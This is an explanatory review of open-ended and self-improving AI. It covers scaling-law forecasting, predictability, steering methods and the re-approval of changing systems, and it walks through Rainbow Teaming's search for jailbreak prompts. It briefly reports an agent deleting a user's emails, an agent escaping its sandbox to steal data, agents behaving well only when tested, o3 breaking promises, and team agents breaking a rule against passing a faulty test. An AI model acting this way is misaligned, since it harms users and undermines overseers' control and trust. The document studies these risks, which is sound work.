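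The pattern is plausible, but the survey ranks evaluators only qualitatively. Models may also improve faster in code and mathematics because companies put more effort and training data into those subjects, not just because answers there are easier to check. A better test would be to train the same system on the same tasks with evaluators of different quality.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and proposes as a law that self-improvement is possible only in domains where somebody can check the results. On this view, a more capable model makes self-improvement more worthwhile in those domains, but extending it to new ones requires building verifiers. The law is too strong if it requires a perfect check, since Hyperagents improved at paper review with only past acceptance decisions as a guide. Those decisions are a noisy measure of quality, but the system could not alter them.

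Even a reliable test can mislead if it covers only part of what people want. Suppose a system solves 5 of 10 test tasks and 60 of the 90 other tasks that its users care about. If a change lets it solve 6 of the test tasks but only 55 of the others, its test score rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of all tasks it solves falls from 65% to 61%. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in its formal model, every change a system accepts can raise its score on such a limited test while its true score falls.

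### Can a system set its own score?

If a fixed score eventually limits a system's improvement, an obvious next step is to let the system change the score. Some systems modify their own evaluators, but few do so without a person checking the results. The survey calls a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" the most consequential case, but research on such systems is sparse.

A system can then raise its score without getting better at anything. For instance, a model that grades its own essays could stop deducting marks for factual errors, even without any intention to cheat. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. The researchers could tell that the model had not improved only because it did not control that test.

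Some systems change the evaluator within limits that people set. In J-Zero, for example, the score changes as the judge learns, but the designers' assumptions about which answers are better still influence how it changes.

A changing score can also come from outside the system. In Picbreeder it came from the visitors, and the networks that drew the pictures had no control over it. Designers could similarly let people revise a self-improving system's goals as it produces new results. This would avoid both fixing one objective for the whole run and letting the system grade itself, but those people would have to keep up with everything it produced.

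## How well can the results of each kind of training be predicted?

A changing system is easier to supervise if people can predict what it will produce. How well they can do this depends on the quantity being predicted, how far ahead they look and what they have already seen. An engineer who followed AlphaGo's training could have expected later versions to beat the current one without knowing which moves they would play. So it would be unfair to compare how well people predict a language model's loss with how well they predict the inventions of an open-ended process.

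### Forecasting the loss

Before training a large model, developers usually train a series of small ones and extrapolate. They rely on scaling laws, equations that link a model's loss to its size, its data or the amount of computation in its training (its compute). *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the version for compute as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A and α are numbers that developers fit to the small runs.

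Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. A floor of 2 fits these results exactly, because the losses are then 1, 0.8 and 0.64 above it, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 0.8. This makes α about 0.097. With 10,000 units the gap should be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the predicted loss is 2.41.

If the developers had skipped the 100-unit run, a floor of 2.5 would have fitted just as well, with gaps of 0.5 and 0.3. That curve predicts a loss of 2.68 at 100 units and 2.56 at 10,000. The two curves differ by nearly four times as much at 10,000 units as at 100, so a small error in the fit matters more the further the developers extrapolate. They also need to keep the training method the same, because changing the data or the optimiser can change the curve.

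Forecasts of this kind have worked well for training runs much larger than those used to make them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for models of particle physics data to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained five more models, with up to 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. The Marin project ran a stricter test with its Delphi language models by registering a forecast in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, came within 0.2% of its final loss and used 1/300 of the compute of the run itself.

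Percentage errors can make these forecasts look better than they are, because loss changes slowly as compute grows. KubeDojo's *The Scaling Laws* reports that the exponent for compute was about 0.05 in a well-known 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by only 11%. Under that law, a forecast of no improvement from 100 times as much compute would be just 26% too high, though an error of 0.2% is still far better than that.

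### Forecasting what a model can do

People usually want to know whether a model will be able to write working code or answer exam questions, not just what its loss will be. A common method is to forecast the loss from the compute, then the test score from the loss. The second step is much less reliable.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed results from 46 tasks in an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no trend.

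A model's score can jump suddenly even when the model improves gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 35% and then to 60%. Giving credit for individual steps would make the improvement smoother and easier to forecast. However, Lourie and colleagues note that some jumps remain no matter which measure is used.

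The researchers also found that apparently minor choices could change the forecast. In one example, they compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test called HellaSwag, both groups followed the same trend when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when loss was measured on programming code. On another test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

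The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments, not the share of all abilities that people can forecast. Some irregular results may also come from poor measurement. For example, one test seemed to have no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

Developers can forecast results better when they keep more of the training setup fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities if their training data have the same composition, even when their architectures differ. The relationship between loss and ability can still be irregular, but developers can measure it in small models and use it to predict the abilities of larger ones, within the range of losses the small models reached.

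*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. The average error was below 3 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit the curves. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the loss forecasts extrapolated to much larger increases in compute. The researchers fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method can't forecast an ability that none of the small models has.

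*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested longer-range forecasts of the pass rate, which is how often models solve problems when they have to write out the answer. On the benchmark it studied, forecasts were useful up to about 100 times the compute of the largest run used to fit them. The relative error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at around 10%. With an error of that size, a true pass rate of 50% would be forecast as about 47% or 54%, and a true rate of 1% as about 0.6% or 1.6%. Developers could therefore misjudge how often a model displays a rare dangerous ability by more than a third in either direction.

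Further training after the main run adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this later training brought out hidden abilities, so that models with similar compute scored very differently. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) found that more compute improves performance overall but helps unevenly across areas of knowledge, so averages can hide differences within one model. Researchers have tried more flexible forecasting methods, including neural networks, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of test scores as a challenge.

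None of these methods predicts what a model will try to do. In CoinRun, a designer could have predicted the agents' training reward perfectly without learning whether they would chase the coin or run to the right. To predict a behaviour, designers need a test that distinguishes it from the alternatives, and they need to think of that test before the behaviour appears.

### Are open-ended processes inherently unpredictable?

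Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI systems are "inherently unpredictable" and that this limits people's ability to anticipate harm. They start from the novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning will always encounter some later artifact with a higher expected loss. They also assume that a lower loss means the observer gave the artifact a higher probability, and conclude that the observer will always give some later artifacts a lower expected probability.

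That conclusion doesn't follow, because a higher probability always means a lower loss for a single prediction, but not necessarily for averages. With cross-entropy, the loss on one artifact is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave it. Suppose the observer always gives artifact 20 a probability of 0.3, so the loss is 1.20. Artifact 40 depends on chance, and the observer gives what appears a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.02 the other half. The losses are 0.11 and 3.91, which average 2.01. Artifact 40 therefore has a higher expected loss than artifact 20, even though its average probability, 0.46, is also higher.

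This happens because the logarithm penalises a confident mistake very heavily. An observer who is usually right but occasionally very wrong can therefore have a high expected loss. Those rare mistakes could matter a great deal for safety, so expected loss may be the better measure. Sheth and colleagues could repair their argument by leaving out probability, but it would then only repeat the novelty condition.

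A larger problem is that the novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning. Real observers can keep watching, and the learnability condition requires that watching longer improves their predictions of any given artifact. Even together, the two conditions don't determine how predictable the next artifact will be. Each of the three formulas below gives the expected loss on artifact T for an observer who has seen t artifacts, and all three satisfy both conditions.

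| Expected loss on artifact T | Expected loss on the next artifact | What happens as the observer keeps watching |
|---|---|---|
| T − t/2 | 1 + t/2 | The next artifact gets harder to predict without limit |
| 2 − 1/(T − t) | 1 | The next artifact is always equally hard |
| (2 − 1/(T − t))/t | 1/t | The next artifact becomes almost perfectly predictable |

With the last formula, even the distant future becomes predictable, because an observer who has seen t artifacts never expects a loss above 2/t. These examples are artificial, and real processes need not behave like any of them. But they show that novelty and learnability alone do not make an open-ended process unpredictable to someone who keeps up with it.

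In practice, the hard part may be keeping up with the system. If it produces artifacts faster than its supervisors can study them, they are in much the same position as the frozen observer. Sheth and colleagues raise this concern about speed separately, and it is a stronger argument than the one from the definition. It applies to some open-ended systems much more than to others, because it depends on how fast the system runs and how many people or tools are monitoring it.

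Sheth and colleagues define harm separately from novelty, as a number h(A) for each artifact A. An observer's estimated risk is the expected value of h given what they have seen. Because h isn't part of the novelty condition, a process that kept inventing surprising chess puzzles could be open-ended even if h were zero for every puzzle. A factory that releases the same pollutant every day is easy to predict but does harm. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that alignment will fail. Whether surprises are dangerous depends on what the process could produce and what its products can affect.

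Their main real-world example doesn't separate the effect of open-endedness from other causes either. An agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. The incident is good evidence that agents on long tasks can fail unexpectedly, but the agent was still pursuing the task it had been given, and the failure didn't require a drive for novelty.

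Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people reason to expect behaviour that earns a high reward. This advantage helps them predict how much reward a system will earn more than how it will earn it. For example, Karl Sims had good reason to expect his virtual creatures to score well on speed, but he had not planned for them to do so by falling over.

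### Running a process again

The expected losses in the definition are averages over random outcomes. Hughes and colleagues point out that an observer could estimate them by watching identical copies of a system. Researchers in artificial life and biology have done something close to this, prompted by a thought experiment from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In 1989 he asked whether evolution would produce anything like humans again if somebody could "replay life's tape", and he doubted that it would.

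In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam made 19 runs of Cosmos, a world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. Every run had the same ancestors and settings, and only the random seed differed. On measures such as program length and population diversity, each run ended up on a significantly different course from roughly a third to a half of the others.

They then compared how much each measure changed from one sample point to the next, and this time found almost no significant differences. The runs changed in similar ways, but small differences accumulated. Similarly, two people who each take 1,000 steps left or right by coin toss follow the same rule but usually end up dozens of steps apart. With only ten sample points per run, the test could have missed modest differences in the rates of change, so the runs may have been slightly less alike than this suggests.

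Taylor and Hallam used the result to work out how many runs to recommend. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of looking statistically the same as the original, the chance that eight reruns all do is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. They therefore recommend nine runs in total to be confident of seeing at least two kinds of outcome, though nine runs could easily miss an outcome that occurs once in a hundred.

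In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species. Populations evolving under the same conditions usually reached similar fitness, but they differed more in their physical traits and more still in their genes. They chose the studies for their variety, so the survey isn't a formal meta-analysis.

Lenski's group began that experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestor. The populations evolved separately in identical flasks for more than 65,000 generations. All 12 developed faster growth and larger cells. Mutations often occurred in the same genes in different populations, but the exact DNA changes were rarely the same.

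After about 31,000 generations, one population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. No other population ever did. Using samples frozen throughout the experiment, Blount and colleagues replayed this population's evolution thousands of times, starting from 16 points in its history. Citrate feeding evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, apparently because an earlier mutation had made it more likely.

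So the chance of a particular result can change during a run without any visible sign. At generation 5,000, a researcher would have had little reason to think this population more likely than the other 11 to evolve citrate feeding. By generation 20,000 it had become more likely to do so, but the researchers could tell only because they had kept the samples and run the replays.

History can also matter less over time. Bacteria from all 12 populations varied greatly in fitness when researchers first moved them to a different sugar, but their fitness became similar within 1,000 generations. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami moved populations of digital organisms to new environments and found that history mattered less when the new environment was very different from the old one. But populations that had evolved few genes for computation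 in their first environment could not acquire them in the second.

### Do independent runs converge?

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to programs written by a language model. The experiment used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to warriors' code, and MAP-Elites kept the best warrior of each kind. The warrior that did best against all previous winners won the round, so the set of opponents grew while the formula for scoring a battle stayed the same.

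The researchers ran this process 96 times, each time from a different starting warrior. They measured each winner's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied. On average, generality rose over the rounds. The winners from different runs also became more alike in which human-written warriors they did well against, but not in their source code.

This convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. Their fitted curves imply that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs also used the same language model, which might have led to similar strategies. The code remained varied, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since different code can carry out the same strategy.

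Kumar and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a warrior's generality without running any battles. They converted its source code into a list of numbers with a standard text model, then fitted a simple linear formula. The formula explained 46% of the variation in generality among warriors it had not seen, so its typical error was about 73% of the error from guessing the average every time. This is better than one might expect, since small changes in code can completely alter a battle. However, the formula needs the code of an existing warrior, so it does not predict which warriors the process will produce next.

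In both the bacteria and the warriors, broad performance recurred more reliably than the means of achieving it, because selection acts directly on performance and many different genes or programs can perform equally well. Similarly, in fixed-objective training, language models from different seeds have nearly the same accuracy but often disagree on individual questions. With either kind of training, the qualities that the process selects for are therefore easier to predict than the details it leaves free.

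Fixed objectives therefore have an advantage, because a designer who has written down the score already knows one quantity that is likely to be predictable. In an open-ended process, somebody has to find such a quantity, and there may not be one. The replay experiments can't show how often there is, because each kept one standard throughout, such as growing in a flask or surviving a battle. In Picbreeder, where each visitor could want something different, a second run might not have repeated even the broad results of the first.

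## How can designers steer an open-ended process, and at what cost?

In fixed-objective training, designers who dislike a result can change the score and train again, but an open-ended process may have no such score. Ecoffet and colleagues compare its designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and incentives for companies but doesn't design their products.

Two imaginary societies that want the same technology illustrate the difficulty of steering an open-ended process. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The free society may find the technology but also discover and publish better weapons, while the controlled one may never get the technology. Designers have several ways to intervene between these extremes.

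### Limiting what the process can produce and keep

Designers can steer an open-ended process most directly by limiting its search space. POET can produce only obstacle courses and walkers, so it cannot design a dangerous virus, however long it runs. This protection needs no monitoring, but it limits novelty, because POET will eventually run out of new courses.

Systems that write code or English have a much larger search space, so some designers restrict which parts of an agent can change. *EvoFSM* (2026) describes a research agent that adapts its strategy to each query within explicit structural limits. According to the paper, many other self-evolving agents are unstable because their changes have few such limits.

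Designers can steer an open-ended process by setting an entry threshold that rejects unsuitable candidates. POET uses one to keep out courses that are too hard or too easy, and Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety requirements to such thresholds. However, a strict threshold can discard candidates that would have been stepping stones to better ones. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes a version of MAP-Elites that reduces this loss by storing candidates that break the design rules in a separate population. This method suits harmless failures, such as a game level with no exit, but it would be a bad way to handle dangerous candidates such as working malware, because it keeps them.

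Designers can also change the evaluator. OMNI-EPIC, for example, uses a language model to reject uninteresting tasks, so changing that model's instructions would redirect the search. The risk is that the search follows the evaluator's mistakes as well as its good judgments.

People can make the selections themselves, as they did in Picbreeder. In an interactive version of MAP-Elites, a user guides the choice of parents at every iteration. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which human input made novelty search more efficient, and suggest testing whether such input can also make the products safer.

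The main burden of steering an open-ended process is the time it takes people. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 70 forty-hour weeks. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest training a model of human preferences to guide the search. Sheth and colleagues suggest lightweight monitors that check everything and pass suspicious cases to better reviewers. Both approaches save time but make the search depend on an automatic evaluator again.

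Editing the archive changes what later candidates can build on. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes deleting unsafe material from agents' memories and returning agents to their last verified state if they drift too far, but it tests neither idea. Deleting one bad artifact may not be enough, because its descendants can inherit the fault. To find those descendants, designers need a record of ancestry like the one the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps. Going back to an earlier state removes the descendants too, but it also removes any useful discoveries made since.

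### Smaller steps, restricted access and later training

Limiting how much an artifact can differ from its parent makes an open-ended process easier to follow. Hughes and colleagues say POET is learnable because its mutations are small, which makes a course's ancestors a good guide to its current features. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests that small changes may also help safe parents produce safe offspring, assuming that larger changes are more likely to break something.

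Small steps can still add up to large changes. If each artifact can be at most 5% more complex than its parent, the hundredth generation can be about 130 times as complex as the first. A limit on step size gives supervisors more time to react, but it doesn't determine where the process goes.

Designers can also restrict a system's access to the outside world, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox did, but such restrictions can fail. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a protected test environment through a previously unknown trick. It reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data, and nobody discovered the incident for several days. Even when isolation works, a system confined to a simulation can't learn what the simulation leaves out. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many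 near-term failures to occur when agents move from simulations into the real world.

The least direct approach is to let the process produce an agent and then modify that agent. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that evolution did not shape wolves and foxes to suit people, yet people bred wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and caused ecological havoc, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

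The fox breeders could observe the trait they wanted and decide which animals reproduced. Nobody had that control over the toads after their release. The comparison suggests that later shaping works best while an agent is still contained. Such shaping may be harder with AI agents than with foxes, because an agent can learn to behave well during tests but not at other times. Charles Ofria's digital organisms similarly evolved to replicate slowly only in his test environment.

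### The forbidden-niche test

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment to measure how well steering works. It builds on an earlier system that used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures, with a niche for each type of object that an image classifier could recognise. Designers would give the search lists of wanted and forbidden niches, then steer it by choosing which pictures to favour as parents. The search would have to find high-scoring pictures for every wanted niche without ever producing one for a forbidden niche.

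Suppose designers want pictures of bicycles and forbid pictures of motorcycles. The search could avoid parents that look like motorcycles, but this could also exclude two-wheeled pictures that are good stepping stones to bicycles. The more closely a forbidden niche resembles a wanted one, the harder it would be to avoid.

The word "ever" makes the test hard to pass. If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring highly in a forbidden niche, a run of a million candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one that does. To reduce this to 1%, designers would have to cut each candidate's chance to about one in 100 million.

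In some settings, testing a candidate is dangerous. Scoring a picture with a classifier is harmless, but testing a bad robot controller can break the robot. The search then has to predict which candidates are dangerous before running them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple version of this problem, in which novelty search has to find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

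Their 2020 paper proposes these tests but doesn't report results. Other evidence suggests that forbidding some niches would worsen the solutions found in others. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches for each cell did. Candidates from one cell can help fill another, so forbidding a niche can also remove candidates that would have helped elsewhere. However, forbidding a few niches is a much smaller change than searching every cell separately, so this evidence doesn't show how much worse the solutions would be.

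### Rainbow Teaming

Sometimes designers want to find dangerous artifacts, because they can then fix the weaknesses that these reveal. Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Their grid had ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. After filling it with initial prompts, the search repeated these steps:

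1. Choose a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells that have weak prompts.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell. Discard it if the wording is too similar to its parent's.
3. Give the new prompt to the model under attack.
4. Have a judge model compare the answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and keep the prompt that produced the less safe answer.

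The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because a score has a maximum, and the search can't rank prompts that have all reached it. Samvelyan and colleagues also say that comparisons agree better with human judgments and reduce the risk of reward hacking.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts produced unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The rate was 98% for two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 classified the answers as safe or unsafe. In a separate check, it agreed with people 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between people. Two simpler versions of the method did worse, one that ignored the archive and one that changed prompts only within their own cells, so using prompts from one cell to create prompts for another helped.

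Steering with the filter in step 2 meant discarding about 24% of the rewritten prompts. It also reduced the share of final prompts that worked, from 99% without the filter to 92% with it. But the filter made the final prompts much less alike, reducing a standard measure of overlap in wording from 0.79 to 0.42.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the method to make Llama 2-chat 7B safer. They ran the search against the model 15 times, which produced 1,500 prompts, and fine-tuned it to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs.

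| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the other three runs that succeeded | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attacks from a new search that succeeded | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics score | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge score | 41.2% | 40.5% |

After fine-tuning, the model resisted almost all of the 300 saved prompts, and its other abilities hardly changed. But a new search could still fill 39% of the grid with successful attacks, so a designer who tested only the saved prompts would have overestimated the model's resistance. An adaptive search is therefore a much tougher test than a fixed set of attacks, even when the fixed set is new to the model.

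The evaluator limits what the method can establish. In a cybersecurity version, an automatic classifier counted every final prompt as a success, while human experts counted 80–94% of them. The grid also has no cell for attack styles that nobody listed. The models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Later researchers have tried to keep the attacks varied. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that most earlier methods train a single attacker, and proposes training several. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate. An attacker that has found one reliable trick can have a very high success rate while missing every other weakness.

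Sheth and colleagues agree that open-ended search can make other systems more robust, but say its own risks still need to be studied. They also suggest using similar methods to attack open-ended systems themselves.

### Can people direct the process and keep it open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues call it an open problem to direct an open-ended system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended. These systems often have no well-defined objective to modify, and their designers intend them to be unpredictable. People need to direct them for reasons besides safety. For instance, a system that explores all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues also want the system to alert people to unexpected artifacts that might be important, since people can't ask for discoveries they haven't imagined.

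Setting boundaries for an open-ended search seems easier than setting its direction. A boundary rules out some artifacts, which may include stepping stones to others, but leaves the search free among the rest. To set a direction, designers need some measure of progress, which can be deceptive in the way Lehman and Stanley described. Rainbow Teaming doesn't solve this problem, because its designers defined all 100 cells beforehand.

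Sheth and colleagues discuss but reject a more sceptical view, that attempts to constrain open-ended systems may be ineffective or so restrictive that they destroy the benefits. Some constraints are effective, since a narrow search space reliably prevents the system from producing anything outside it. But the sceptics have a point about restrictiveness, because the most dependable limits remove the most possibilities, while the more permissive ones rely on evaluators, supervisors or sandboxes that can fail.

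### Must safety, speed and novelty conflict?

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximise safety, speed (how fast it produces artifacts) and novelty all at once. They also make the stronger claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

They assert both claims without a proof or an experiment. Their example is the agent OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public collection of skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. The example shows that a fast-growing system can have serious security problems, but not that slower growth would have prevented them. The number of skills also doesn't measure novelty, since thousands of them could do similar things.

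The stronger claim is false as a general rule. If a system can produce only harmless chess puzzles, its designers can make it faster and its puzzles more varied without making anyone less safe. The claim is more plausible when some artifacts are dangerous and people have to check them. Suppose reviewers can check 100 artifacts a day and 1% of artifacts are harmful. If the system produces 100 a day, reviewers can check them all. If it produces 1,000, they can check only a tenth, and about nine harmful artifacts a day get through. But if a better tool lets them check 1,000 just as carefully, the system can run ten times faster with no loss of safety.

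Speed and safety therefore conflict when checking capacity is fixed, but designers can increase it. A single improvement that raised two of the three qualities without reducing the third would disprove the stronger claim.

Researchers could test the weaker claim by running one process under many constraints, with the same computing budget each time, and measuring all three qualities in each run. If one setting was best on all three, that process would be a counterexample. If every gain in one quality came with a loss in another, the results would support a trade-off for that process and budget. The forbidden-niche test could provide such data because it counts both useful and dangerous discoveries.

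### Do groups of agents regulate themselves?

Some researchers hope that good behaviour will emerge without much steering. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024), ten agents based on Claude 2.1 chose whom to talk to over 30 rounds. Some then played a game in pairs. Each player had $100 and could put any amount into a shared pot, which grew by 30% before the players split it equally. Each dollar contributed returned 65 cents to each player, so the pair gained but the contributor lost 35 cents.

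Agents without the earlier conversations contributed $72.50 on average. Two pairs of agents from the group contributed $87.80 and $97. After meeting a selfish player, agents without the conversations cut their contributions by $38.50 on average, while those from the group cut theirs by $20.25 and $13.25. The conversations may have made the agents more cooperative, but the evidence comes from a few selected agents in one small group. Lai and colleagues found that their agents' conversations were relentlessly positive, which they attribute to how companies train such models. That training may therefore explain the cooperation as much as any norms that emerged do.

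The trilemma in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* points the other way. Wang and colleagues argue that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe. Let π* stand for human safety standards and Θₜ for the agents' parameters after round t. If the agents learn only from their own output, then

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information. The agents can't gain information about human standards from one another, but the formula allows them to keep all that they have. To show that safety declines, Wang and colleagues also assume that safe behaviours fade when they and similar behaviours are missing from the training sample. If a behaviour makes up 0.1% of the agents' output and a round uses 1,000 samples, the sample will miss it 37% of the time.

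The argument raises a reasonable worry about agents that only imitate samples, but it doesn't show that safety must decline in every isolated system. Designers could give the agents a fixed set of safety rules and use it to filter every sample.

Wang and colleagues also ran two kinds of self-improving system for 20 rounds. In the one based on reinforcement learning, the harmfulness of answers to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both kinds became less truthful. They didn't compare these systems with ones that received outside corrections, so the experiment doesn't establish that isolation caused the decline. The results are still a reason to design sandboxes that block an agent's actions on the world without cutting off human feedback.

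Newer evidence suggests that group behaviour can depend on small details. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes coding tasks that included one faulty test, which agents were forbidden to write code to pass. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule, compared with 33% of agents in teams during the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The researchers traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When they gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 broke the rule.

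Designers can therefore greatly change a group's behaviour with one sentence, even by accident. Lai and colleagues' cooperative agents may show what a group can do under favourable conditions, but designers can't count on groups to correct bad behaviour on their own.

### What builders expect

Jeff Clune, who helped propose the forbidden-niche test, is now building self-improving AI at Recursive. In July 2026 he told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. Schlak found the company's founders guarded about how they are proceeding, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how they plan to steer the system.

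Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was less optimistic. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, while people still supervise it.

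Yang describes the need for people to choose goals and check results as a gap on the way to autonomous systems. For now, that need also gives people two ways to steer. If builders create systems that can do both tasks themselves, they will have to decide which of the two to keep for people.

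## How can a system that keeps changing be approved as safe?

Checking a changing system by its results is harder because each test measures only the version tested. In the promise-keeping test by Højmark and colleagues, for example, a late version of o3 broke its promise more than twice as often as an early version that had learned the same thing about its grader. Anyone who tested the early version and released the late one would have badly underestimated how often the released version broke its promise.

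Fixed-objective training usually ends before release, so developers can test the finished model and release it unchanged, whereas an open-ended process has no finished version to test.

### Why approval can expire

Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something that can change over time, so nobody can verify it once and for all. They count an artifact as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Approval fails over time if an earlier artifact meets this standard and a later one doesn't:

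R(t, j) ≤ ε and R(t, k) > ε, for some t < j < k

where R(t, k) is the average harm that an observer who has seen the first t artifacts expects from artifact k.

Suppose deleting a customer's file counts as a harm of 1, and the threshold for expected harm is 0.01 per session. After studying the first 10 versions of an agent, a tester expects version 11 to delete a file in 0.5% of sessions and version 30 to do so in 3%. The tester can approve version 11, but that approval shouldn't extend to version 30.

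Both estimates in the formula come from the same moment, so this tester already knows that version 30 will be too risky and can give the approval an expiry date. It would be worse if the tester expected 0.5% for both versions and was wrong about version 30. The formula doesn't count that as a failure, because the original estimate never crosses the threshold. To catch such mistakes, testers have to examine version 30 itself and compare the result with their original estimate.

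The formula also applies to an ordinary model that a company retrains every month. Open-ended processes make the problem harder because a later artifact may be a new kind of thing that the original test doesn't measure.

### Tracing how an artifact arose

When a version fails, testers need to know why so that they can find other artifacts with the same fault. Sheth and colleagues argue that this is difficult in open-ended systems because testers often can't recreate the feedback the system received or the states it passed through. Testers could look for the cause by changing one thing and rerunning the system, but a small change can alter the course of the whole run, which makes its direct effect hard to isolate.

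Sheth and colleagues also blame the lack of an explicit training objective, but this explanation is less convincing. Researchers can usually repeat a self-contained simulation by reusing its random seed, whether or not it has an objective, but they can't repeat a run that depended on websites that have since changed or on what visitors happened to like that day.

Testers can sometimes trace an artifact even if they can't reproduce it. A second run of Picbreeder would probably never produce the same skull, but Kumar and colleagues could still find the stage at which the skull's ancestors became symmetric. However, a record of ancestors shows only which changes came before a fault, not whether those changes caused it. Blount and colleagues needed frozen bacteria and thousands of replays of their evolution to find out when citrate feeding had become more likely. Developers who want similar evidence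 about an agent need working copies of its earlier versions as well as a log of changes.

### Agents with frozen weights

Developers can freeze a model's weights after testing it, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes to the code around an unchanged language model made the agent much better at coding.

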